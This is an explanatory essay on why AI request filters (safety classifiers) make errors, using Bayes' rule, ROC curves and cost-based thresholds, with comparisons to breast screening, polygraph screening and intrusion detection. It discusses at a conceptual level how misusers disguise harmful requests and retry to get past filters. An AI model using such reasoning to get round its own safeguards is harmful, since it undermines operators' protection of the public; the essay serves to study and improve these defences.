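# Why filters for harmful AI requests fail differently for narrow and diffuse harms

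## What a filter can and cannot know: prevalence, overlap and thresholds

A request filter automatically checks the messages people send to an AI model and the answers it returns. AI companies run these filters because a model that helps a student with chemistry could also help someone make a weapon, and because there are far too many messages for people to read. The filter scores each message by how harmful it looks. When the score passes a set level, the operator's software refuses the request, sends it to a weaker model or takes some other step.

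Every filter stops some harmless requests and lets some harmful ones through. Better engineering reduces both mistakes up to a point, beyond which their numbers depend on how rare harmful requests are, how closely they resemble harmless ones, and how much the operator minds each kind of mistake. Doctors, psychologists and signal engineers faced the same problem long before chatbots, and much of the mathematics dates from the 1950s.

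### What a filter is and what it does

The simplest filter is the model itself. During training, developers reward it for declining certain requests, and it then produces refusals the same way it produces any other answer. A refusal has no separate score, so an operator cannot easily make the filter slightly stricter or looser.

A separate classifier does produce a score. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes its safety classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect when a user asks the main model for something off limits, or when the model starts to produce it. An input classifier scores the user's message, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaces this pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with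 the question, because some answers look harmless without the question. Classifiers can also check text that the user didn't type. On Fable 5, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, the checks cover files, web search results and stored memory, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so a document that somebody else wrote can trigger a block.

When a classifier flags a request, the operator can block it, either before the answer starts or partway through. The operator can also have a less capable model answer instead, as Fable 5 does by default in Anthropic's own apps, with a notice to the user. The weaker model has its own safety checks and may also refuse. Other options are to respond with a warning or a helpline number, queue the conversation for human review, or consult a second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues built a system in which a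 fast first stage passes about a tenth of all traffic to a slower, more accurate second stage. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computing time, but the user still gets an answer. The choice of action determines how serious a false alarm is, and therefore how strict the filter should be.

### Counting the mistakes

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all requests that are truly harmful. It can also be measured as a share of users, which may give a very different figure. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of truly harmful requests that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful.

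Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both start with the number of harmful requests that the filter flagged. Recall divides that number by the total number of harmful requests, and precision divides it by the total number of flagged requests. The psychologists Meehl and Rosen had noticed colleagues mistaking a test's recall for its precision, and their 1955 paper, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, is the classic treatment of the problem. A later paper, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, reported an experiment in which people made the same mistake even when they were trying to be accurate and had supplied the base rates themselves.

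Precision follows from the other three quantities. Suppose N requests arrive and a share π of them is harmful, and the filter has recall r and false-positive rate f. Of the πN harmful requests it flags rπN. Of the (1 − π)N harmless ones it flags f(1 − π)N. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of the two, and N drops out:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule. It is often handier in odds, where the odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends the odds form as the simpler way to read a medical study, and for a filter it runs:

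odds that a flagged request is harmful = π/(1 − π) × r/f

π/(1 − π) is the prior odds that a request is harmful, before the filter has run. r/f is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the filter is to flag a harmful request than a harmless one. Engineers can work on improving r/f, but they have little control over π.

Two invented cases illustrate the formula. In the narrow case, one request in a million is harmful, and the filter has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, close to the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for live traffic. Out of a million requests, the filter flags about 1 harmful one and 500 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.2%. In the diffuse case, 2% of requests are harmful, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10%. Out of a million requests, 20,000 are harmful. The filter catches 16,000 of these, misses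 4,000 and flags 98,000 harmless requests, so its precision is about 14%.

The diffuse filter's precision is some seventy times higher, but it turns away 98,000 harmless requests per million, while the narrow filter turns away 500. The narrow filter's precision is low because almost none of the requests it screens are harmful. For half its flags to be right at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall some five hundredfold, to about one in a million. A filter could therefore be excellent even if 99.8% of its refusals hit innocent people. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less useful than precision, because software that approved everything would be right 99.9999% of the time in the narrow case.

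An average false-positive rate can also mislead, because false alarms are not evenly distributed. If all 500 were among 10,000 requests about chemistry, people asking about chemistry would face a false-positive rate of 5% and everyone else a rate of zero. For this reason, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the system that Cunningham and colleagues set out to improve, reports tests on scientific material as well as everyday questions.

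### When a valid test makes things worse

Meehl and Rosen opened their paper by saying that a test should produce more correct decisions than one could reach from the base rates alone. They added that it was impossible to judge most published tests by this standard, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, restated the results with small worked examples. In one, 10% of a clinic's patients are psychotic, and a test detects 85% of them but wrongly flags 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, the test misses 15 of the 100 who are psychotic and mislabels 135 of the 900 who are not, for a total of 150 errors. A clinician who called nobody psychotic would make only 100. The test is valid, in that a positive result raises the chance of psychosis, but using it still adds mistakes. In another example, a revised index for schizophrenia detects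 an additional 20% of schizophrenic patients but wrongly flags an additional 5% of the others, which Meehl concedes "surely looks encouraging". If one patient in ten is schizophrenic, the revision correctly identifies 20 more patients in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 45 more.

By that standard both invented filters fail. Per million requests, an operator who approved everything would make 1 mistake in the narrow case and 20,000 in the diffuse case, while the filters make about 500 and 102,000. Few people would conclude that a company should switch off its bioweapons filter, because, as Meehl explains in a footnote, the comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. An operator who decides how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss can put that ratio into the inequality. The narrow filter beats having no filter if a miss is more than about 526 times as bad as a false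 alarm (500 false alarms for an average of 0.95 catches). For the diffuse filter the break-even ratio is only about 6. Whether either filter is worth running therefore depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, as well as on its error rates.

### Overlap, and the curve a filter moves along

Engineers cannot simply build a filter with higher recall and fewer false alarms, because harmful and harmless requests overlap in the features a filter measures. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. In its illustration, healthy eyes show pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. Because of this overlap, a doctor who uses 30 as the cut-off will miss some disease and alarm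 some healthy people. Lowering the cut-off to 20 finds more glaucoma but also causes more false alarms.

A filter gives each request a score and acts on those that score above a threshold. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from electronic signal detection). The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the filter flags nothing, to the upper right, where it flags everything. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along the same curve, and reaching a higher curve takes better evidence. A common summary is the area under the curve, A, which equals the probability that the filter scores a randomly drawn harmful request above a randomly drawn harmless one. A is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect filter.

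The standard simplification assumes that the scores of harmless requests follow a bell-shaped normal distribution and that the scores of harmful requests follow another of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the separation, written d′ ("d-prime"). A single pair of rates is enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

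Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The formula gives 1.64 + 3.29, or about 4.9, in the narrow case and 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, in the diffuse case.

Separation is a fairer basis than precision for comparing filters because it doesn't depend on prevalence. The two bell curves barely overlap at the narrow filter's separation of 4.9, but they overlap heavily at the diffuse filter's 2.1. The diffuse filter's A is still 0.93, which would be respectable in medicine. Of three HIV blood tests that Swets and colleagues discuss, two scored 0.97 and one 0.92. But no threshold makes the diffuse filter perform as well as the narrow one. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, its recall drops from 80% to about 12%. At 95% recall, it flags about 32% of harmless requests.

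The bell curves are a simplification. A false-positive rate of 0.05% lies far out in the tail, where real scores need not follow the formula, so 4.9 is a rough summary. People with harmful aims also try to fool the filter, whereas glaucoma patients do not try to lower their eye pressure before an examination. Anthropic notes that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This disguise moves the scores of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones, so recall on a fixed set of test prompts may overstate recall against people trying to evade the filter.

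### The ceiling on a filter that has only the text

Some of the overlap comes from the classifier, and a larger model or better training data will reduce it, but the rest comes from the requests themselves. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about growing a certain virus, word for word, and one of them means harm. A filter that uses only the text must give all 1,000 messages the same score, so it can block all of them, block none, or choose at random. More training will not help, because the text contains no information about which sender means harm.

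Real requests come close to this. Anthropic points out that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A request for help growing the pathogen may look identical whether or not the aim is a vaccine.

The general form of the argument uses the likelihood ratio again, this time for each possible text t:

L(t) = probability of t among harmful requests / probability of t among harmless requests

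In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result which implies that flagging texts in order of L, highest first, gives the best possible recall at every false-positive rate. Real classifiers estimate L with varying accuracy, and their ROC curves can approach the curve of this ideal ranking but never rise above it.

Raising the curve requires information that is not in the text, such as who is asking, what the same account asked last week, or what happened to the answer afterwards. In a medical example from Swets and colleagues, a statistical rule for judging whether prostate cancer had advanced reached an A of only .58 from the patient's age. Adding a blood test raised it to .74, a biopsy score to .81, and features from a magnetic resonance scan to .86. None of the gain came from moving a threshold. Similarly, a filter that uses a verified profession or an account's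 history is a new test with its own ceiling. The exchange classifier is a small step in that direction because it uses the question as well as the answer.

### Where to put the threshold

A threshold turns "evidence that is a matter of degree" into a yes or a no, in the words of Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*. Where it should go follows from a short calculation. Take one request, and let p be the probability that it is harmful, given its score. If the operator blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If the operator allows it, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

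p/(1 − p) > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

A filter should block a request when the odds that it is harmful exceed the damage from a false alarm divided by the damage from a miss. An operator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should block any request with odds of harm above 1 to 100, and so knowingly block many requests that are probably innocent.

The odds of harm equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the score, so the same rule also works as a threshold on the evidence:

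block when L > (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for electronic signals. The full version also includes the benefits of correct decisions, which one can count as part of the two costs. On the ROC graph, L at the threshold equals the slope of the curve at that point. When the required L is high, the threshold therefore belongs near the lower left of the graph, where the curve is steep and the filter flags very little. The revision of Meehl's schizophrenia index raised recall by 20 points and false positives by 5, a slope of 4, but with a prevalence of one in ten and equal costs, the formula required a slope of at least 9.

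Prevalence can matter as much as the harm from each kind of error. Swets and colleagues describe how the HIV tests were used in groups whose infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to about 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With those harms held constant, the best threshold falls from a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 in the first group to nearly 1 in the second. But manufacturers had chosen their thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm means discarding a usable pint, and did not change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same point in a debate in philosophy of science over whether moral values should affect how much evidence a scientist demands. They argue that if values do set such a threshold, nobody can place it without base-rate information.

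The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse than a false alarm a miss must be to justify it. Under the bell-curve model, a request that only just trips the narrow filter has a likelihood ratio of about 58. (The figure of 1,900 from r/f is higher because it averages over everything the filter flags, including the blatant cases.) With prior odds of one to a million, that borderline request has about one chance in 17,000 of being harmful, so the threshold makes sense for an operator who regards a miss as about 17,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For the diffuse filter, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is about 1.6, and a miss would have to be about 31 times as bad as a false alarm.

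Developers may prefer to avoid naming such a number. *Constitutional Classifiers* set limits on the false-positive rate and then searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) within those limits. Swets and colleagues list this among the simpler goals, suitable when one can say that a certain false-positive rate is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. This approach is attractive for very rare harms because their prevalence is hard to estimate. But at any given prevalence, a cap on false positives still implies a judgement about how bad a false positive is relative to a missed harmful request, which the operator has left unstated.

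The harm of a false alarm and the value of a catch both depend on what the filter does when it fires. A refusal leaves a harmless user with nothing, whereas a fallback to a weaker model leaves them with a somewhat worse answer. A fallback therefore makes false alarms less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold and more false alarms. A catch is also worth slightly less if the weaker model still gives some help to the person the filter was meant to stop. Where misses could be catastrophic, following the rule means blocking a band of requests that are almost certainly fine. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and draws it as a strip of "very likely benign" content on the blocked side of the boundary. An operator could unblock that strip by raising the threshold, but would then miss more of the harmful requests that score in the same range.

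### Narrow and diffuse harms

A narrow harm is a category defined by content that few harmless users ask for and where a single answer can do great damage, such as instructions for producing a nerve agent. A diffuse harm is a category where harm depends on intent, context or accumulation, and where harmless users often use the same words. An example is political comments that one person posts under hundreds of false names, since any one of them could be somebody's sincere opinion.

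Each label combines three properties: how prevalent the harmful requests are, how much they overlap with harmless ones, and whether the harm sits in one answer or builds up over many. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. The table shows the two invented cases with their separations swapped. Each prevalence keeps its original cost ratio, and the threshold is set by the cost rule.

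| Prevalence | Separation (d′) | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4.9 | 17,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 2.1 | 17,000 | 20% | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.01% |
| 2% | 4.9 | 31 | 99% | 0.5% | 5,100 | 80% |
| 2% | 2.1 | 31 | 80% | 10% | 98,000 | 14% |

Filtering is easy when a harm is common and overlaps little with harmless use. The filter catches nearly all of the harm, and most of what it flags is harmful. An image file that investigators have already identified as abuse material is an example, because harmless users hardly ever send it, however many copies are in circulation.

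Rare harm with heavy overlap is the hardest combination to filter. At the same stakes as the narrow case, the rule catches only a fifth of the harmful requests, because catching more would block too many harmless ones. To reach 95% recall, an operator would have to block about 316,000 harmless requests per million, which is justified only if a miss is more than three million times as bad as a false alarm. Some people would accept that ratio for a request that might contribute to a pandemic, but it would be absurd for most other harms. Much dual-use work in biology, meaning knowledge or help that serves both legitimate and harmful ends, seems to fall in or near this combination. Harmful requests there are rare and high-stakes, as with narrow harms, but they overlap heavily with legitimate ones, as with diffuse harms.

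The table has no column for accumulation, and the cost rule as it stands handles it badly. A fraud might consist of a thousand polite messages, each with a likelihood ratio close to 1 and each doing little damage alone. The rule, applied to one message at a time, lets them all through, which is the right decision for each message but allows the fraud to go ahead. An operator that scores accounts instead of requests can add up the weak evidence until it is strong enough to act on, though only after some of the messages have gone out. That delay may be tolerable in a fraud of a thousand messages, but not when the first answer does the damage.

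## Breast screening, polygraphs and intrusion alarms: what older screening programmes found

Hospitals, security agencies and network engineers screened for rare events long before AI companies did, and some of them published detailed counts of their mistakes. Most alarms in breast screening are false, yet health services keep running it. A scientific committee that examined polygraph tests for American government employees also estimated how many alarms would be false, and advised against relying on the tests. These decisions differ largely because of what happens after an alarm.

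### Breast screening: a cheap test followed by a better one

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. In 2024/25 it screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). The year before, it screened about 1.95 million women and referred 68,664 of them for further checks, which found 16,677 cancers, as Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports. Precision, the share of referred women who had cancer, was therefore about 24%. About 52,000 women were referred although they did not have cancer, which makes the false-positive rate about 2.7% of all screened women without cancer.

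Recall is harder to work out because it depends on the cancers that the mammogram missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that counted them. Half of the nearly 106,000 women in the trial had the standard service, in which two radiologists read each image. The trial counted as a miss any "interval cancer", meaning one diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last. The standard service had a recall of 73.8%, a false-positive rate of 1.5% and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. If those 1.76 are the missed 26.2%, about 6.7 women in every 1,000 had cancer. The radiologists found about 5 of them and called back about 15 women without cancer, so their precision was 25%, close to the English figure.

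By Meehl and Rosen's standard this programme should close, because it makes about 17 mistakes per 1,000 women and a doctor who told everybody they were healthy would make 7. But a false alarm leads only to more X-rays, an ultrasound scan and sometimes a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a small piece of tissue for a laboratory to examine. Nobody has an operation because of a mammogram alone. With three false alarms for each cancer found, screening is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than three times as bad as calling back a healthy woman. This comparison leaves out the harm of unnecessary treatment. NHS England acknowledges that some women are treated for slow-growing cancers that would never have troubled them, and a biopsy can't prevent this because the cancers are real.

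The odds form of Bayes' rule explains why the second test helps so much:

odds after both tests = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the first test × likelihood ratio of the second

In the Swedish trial, a positive mammogram multiplied the odds of cancer by about 49 (a recall of 73.8% divided by a false-positive rate of 1.5%), from 1 to 148 up to about 1 to 3. A follow-up test with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have a likelihood ratio of 19. If the hospital gave this test to every woman, its precision would be about 11%, compared with about 86% if it tested only the women whom the mammogram had flagged. Since only 20 women in every 1,000 would need the follow-up test, the hospital could use one that is slow and expensive.

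The multiplication works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. A biopsy examines tissue, whereas a second look at the same X-ray would repeat many of the first look's errors. Recall falls to 70% (73.8% times 95%), because women cleared by the first test never get the second. The usual solution is to set a low threshold for the first test and rely on the second for precision, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their two-stage classifier.

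Countries have chosen different levels for the first threshold. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* collected three-dimensional mammograms from five American registries between 2011 and 2018. According to a summary by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), radiologists flagged 8.3% of examinations and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000, with a recall of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2%. Their precision was about 7%, less than a third of the Swedish figure.

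Most of the gap in precision between the American and Swedish radiologists comes from where they set the threshold for calling women back, rather than from how well they read mammograms. The separation between cancers and healthy breasts is about 2.6 standard deviations in the American data and 2.8 in the Swedish, but the Americans catch more of the cancers and call back about five times as many healthy women. The comparison is rough, since the women's ages, the imaging methods and the length of follow-up all differ. Thresholds also vary among American radiologists. In the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, 96.4% of radiologists fell within the recommended range for the number of cancers they found, but only 71.5% did for the share of examinations they flagged.

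In the other half of the Swedish trial, software improved the test itself by deciding whether one or two radiologists should read each image and by helping them spot suspicious areas. Recall rose to 80.5% while specificity stayed at 98.5%, which no change of threshold could have achieved.

### Why published accuracy figures run high

Researchers usually measure a test's accuracy on cases whose true status they already know, and that status is easiest to establish in clear cases. A scan will be better at telling patients with large tumours from healthy young volunteers than at finding cancer in a clinic, where tumours are small and healthy people have cysts and scars. This drop in accuracy from clear cases to borderline ones is called the spectrum effect.

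The drop can be large. Suppose a filter's designers test it on blatantly harmful prompts, whose scores average 3 standard deviations above those of harmless ones. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the filter catches 75% of the harmful prompts. If real misusers write more carefully, and their prompts average only 1.5 standard deviations above harmless ones, the same threshold catches 20%. The false-positive rate can also be worse in use than in testing. If the designers used everyday chat as their harmless examples, and working chemists' requests score one standard deviation higher on average, the filter wrongly flags about 9% of the chemists' requests.

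Verification bias arises when doctors check a larger share of the people who test positive than of those who test negative. Suppose 700 people screened have a disease and the test flags 490 of them, a recall of 70%. Doctors examine everyone with a positive result but only a tenth of those with a negative one, so they find 21 of the 210 missed cases. They now know of 511 cases, of which the test caught 490, so they report a recall of 96%.

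Breast screening largely avoids this by waiting, because a missed cancer is usually found later. The British government's leaflet *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments* says that around 3 in every 1,000 women with a normal result develop breast cancer before their next appointment, and that the NHS routinely reviews their earlier images. Most of these cancers grew after the mammogram, some were present but did not show up on it, and the readers may have overlooked a small number. A trial that counts all these cancers as misses therefore somewhat understates recall.

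An AI company can look for its misses by reading a random sample of the requests its filter let through. The invented diffuse filter misses 4,000 harmful requests per million, so a sample of 10,000 would turn up about 45. The invented narrow filter misses only one request in 20 million, so a reviewer could read 10,000 requests a week for decades and probably never find a miss. Operators of narrow filters therefore have to estimate recall largely from prompts they write or commission, and the spectrum effect can bias those estimates.

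### The polygraph and the ten spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used it to screen staff at its laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science behind such screening and included an example that could help anyone designing a filter for rare harms.

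The example has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The committee assumed the test had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which it considered better than the evidence supported, and calculated the results at two thresholds.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
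| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The sensitive threshold catches six more spies but also fails another 1,559 loyal employees, about 260 for each additional spy caught.

Someone worried enough about nuclear secrets might accept a ratio of 260 to 1 if there were a good way to sort through the 1,606 people who failed. The committee pointed out that doctors screening for rare conditions either start with a test far more accurate than the polygraph or follow the first test with a better one. "Such a follow-up test does not exist for the polygraph," it wrote. Investigators would therefore have to examine each person in detail, with hundreds of innocent people under suspicion for every spy.

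The committee concluded that the polygraph gave the department "an unacceptable choice" between too many loyal employees falsely judged deceptive and too many major threats left undetected. It found that the test was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. If agencies used it anyway, the committee said, a failed test should only trigger further investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee.

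Actual performance was probably worse than in the example. The committee drew on 57 studies, all of which concerned a specific incident, typically a mock crime. Only four added the generic questions that screening uses, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. A volunteer lying about a mock theft knows what the lie is and has little to lose, whereas a real employee may not know whether a careless conversation at a conference counts. In studies of real investigations, researchers often had no independent way to establish who had lied, and the test could affect the outcome they were using to judge it, a problem close to verification bias. If a suspect fails and then confesses, the test looks accurate, but a suspect who lies and passes may not be questioned again, so the error may never be discovered.

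False alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly among truthful people. Fear of being disbelieved can produce the same bodily reactions as lying, and the committee cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that resemble deception. People can also deliberately change every reaction that a polygraph measures, through mental or physical effort, and the spies it is meant to find have the strongest reason to learn how. Laboratory studies suggest that some liars can pass this way.

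The National Research Council did see some value in polygraph screening. It may deter spies from applying for jobs and may prompt confessions, but these benefits come from people's belief in the machine and would exist even if it were inaccurate. Officials who trust the polygraph too much may also relax other precautions. Before the report came out, Congress had already told the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph rules and to take the committee's findings into account. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to abolishing it for applicants and employees.

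### Intrusion alarms and the demand for one in 100,000

Computer security has a similar problem, with even rarer targets. An intrusion detection system scans computers' activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In 2000, Axelsson calculated how accurate such a system would have to be in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

Axelsson's imaginary site has a few dozen computers and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in about 10 records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an attack. If the detector catches every attack and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of attacks, 58% of alarms are still real. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1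 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every attack. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so that rate would mean 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. By then, he writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

Recall hardly matters in this calculation, and the false-positive rate matters enormously. The precision formula gives a handy rule. Half of all alarms are right when true and false alarms are equally numerous, and for rare events that happens when

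false-positive rate ≈ recall × prevalence

The table applies the rule to each of the older programmes. For the polygraph and for intrusions, the inputs are the authors' assumptions.

| Programme | Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Rate at which half the alarms would be right | Precision | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish mammograms, standard reading | 6.7 in 1,000 | 74% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 25% | 2.8 |
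| American 3D mammograms | 6.6 in 1,000 | 87% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 7% | 2.6 |
| Polygraph, sensitive threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 16% | 0.08% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| Polygraph, strict threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 4.9% | 1.8 |
| Axelsson's target for intrusions | 2 in 100,000 | 70% | 0.001% | 0.0014% | 58% | 4.8 |

Axelsson's target requires almost the same separation as the hypothetical narrow filter, and far more than mammography achieves. Medicine seldom screens for anything as rare as his intrusions. The same problem of low base rates makes suicide hard to predict.

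It is less certain that security officers need half their alarms to be right. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. He also cites old burglars' advice to test an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A filter that refuses requests automatically can run at a much lower precision because there is no guard to lose trust in it, but the limit applies again if people have to read what the filter flags.

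Axelsson then compared his target with published tests of real detectors. Some looked for signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, and others looked for anomalies, meaning any behaviour that was unusual for that user or machine. The best signature detector came close to the target, but the anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times as often as the target allowed. Among all the systems he examined, the weaker ones would have been right in between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms.

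But signatures work only on attacks that somebody has already described. In an evaluation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the signature detectors' recall fell sharply on new kinds of attack, without a matching rise in false alarms. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but left the background traffic the same, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar behaviour that was innocent. If he was right, the spectrum effect made the measured false-positive rate too low.

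The required rate also depends on the unit counted. Two intrusions a day are 2 in 100,000 events, but if each came through a different user's account, they would be 2 accounts out of about 24. Axelsson calls this the unit of analysis problem and leaves it open. A detector that classifies accounts works with a far higher prevalence, but it has to analyse thousands of events for each account and may produce a result too late. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and studies how long an operator should wait before acting on one.

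### What rarity does to human reviewers

Companies often send flagged requests to human reviewers, who are supposed to check which flags are correct, as a biopsy does in breast screening. The share of harmful requests among those they review is the filter's precision. For the hypothetical narrow filter, that is about one in 500, and people are bad at spotting things that rare.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a task somewhat like searching luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

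One explanation is that people get used to answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half the participants had a key to correct their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the misses without the key were slips in which people saw the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on each image, while the participants took less than three.

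Evidence from a hospital suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session, where half the cases were positive. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The comparison is imperfect because one set of readings took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. The researchers argue that motivation should have favoured the clinic, where the radiologists believed that they were reading real patients’ mammograms.

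*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when targets became rare, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. By contrast, players of a baggage-scanning game spotted only 27% of illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The baggage result suggests that people can miss an unusual kind of target even when other targets are common.

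*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people demanded much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but they could tell targets from everything else about as well. They had moved along the same ROC curve to a stricter threshold. Some of this shift is sensible, because under the cost rule the threshold should be stricter when prevalence falls. The average shift is probably overestimated, since small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Most experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, where many flagged-request queues would be.

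The effect was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. People seem to learn to expect nothing when they are repeatedly told that nothing was there. Real reviewers seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues note that in some sorting tasks without feedback, the shift goes the other way, and people stretch a category to include more as examples of it become rarer. If reviewers shift in these ways, the effect may differ between narrow and diffuse harms. A reviewer looking for a recognisable recipe in a long stream of innocent chemistry may start to overlook it, while one deciding what counts as harassment, without being told the right answers, may gradually start to find it in milder remarks.

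*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested an obvious remedy, planting known examples in the queue, and found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people check the same images. Reviewers' misses matter for filters because they add to the filter's own. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and a reviewer misses 30% of the harmful requests in the queue, together they catch about 67%.

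### Where the comparison with AI filters breaks down

Bayes' rule and the two biases in measuring accuracy apply to requests just as they do to mammograms. But the older programmes are a weaker guide to what happens once people start responding to the filter.

Spies and hackers adapt to the test, unlike tumours or glaucoma. Axelsson observed that a company selling a signature detector cannot keep the signatures secret from attackers. Adapting is even easier for someone trying to misuse an AI model, because each refusal shows them what the filter catches. They can also try again at once, whereas a woman in England waits three years for her next mammogram. Recall per request is therefore a poor measure of how many people a filter stops. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a filter with 95% recall, about 40% of people who tried ten times would get through at least once.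 The real share may be lower, since a filter that recognises the subject may stop all ten attempts, or higher, since people learn from their failures.

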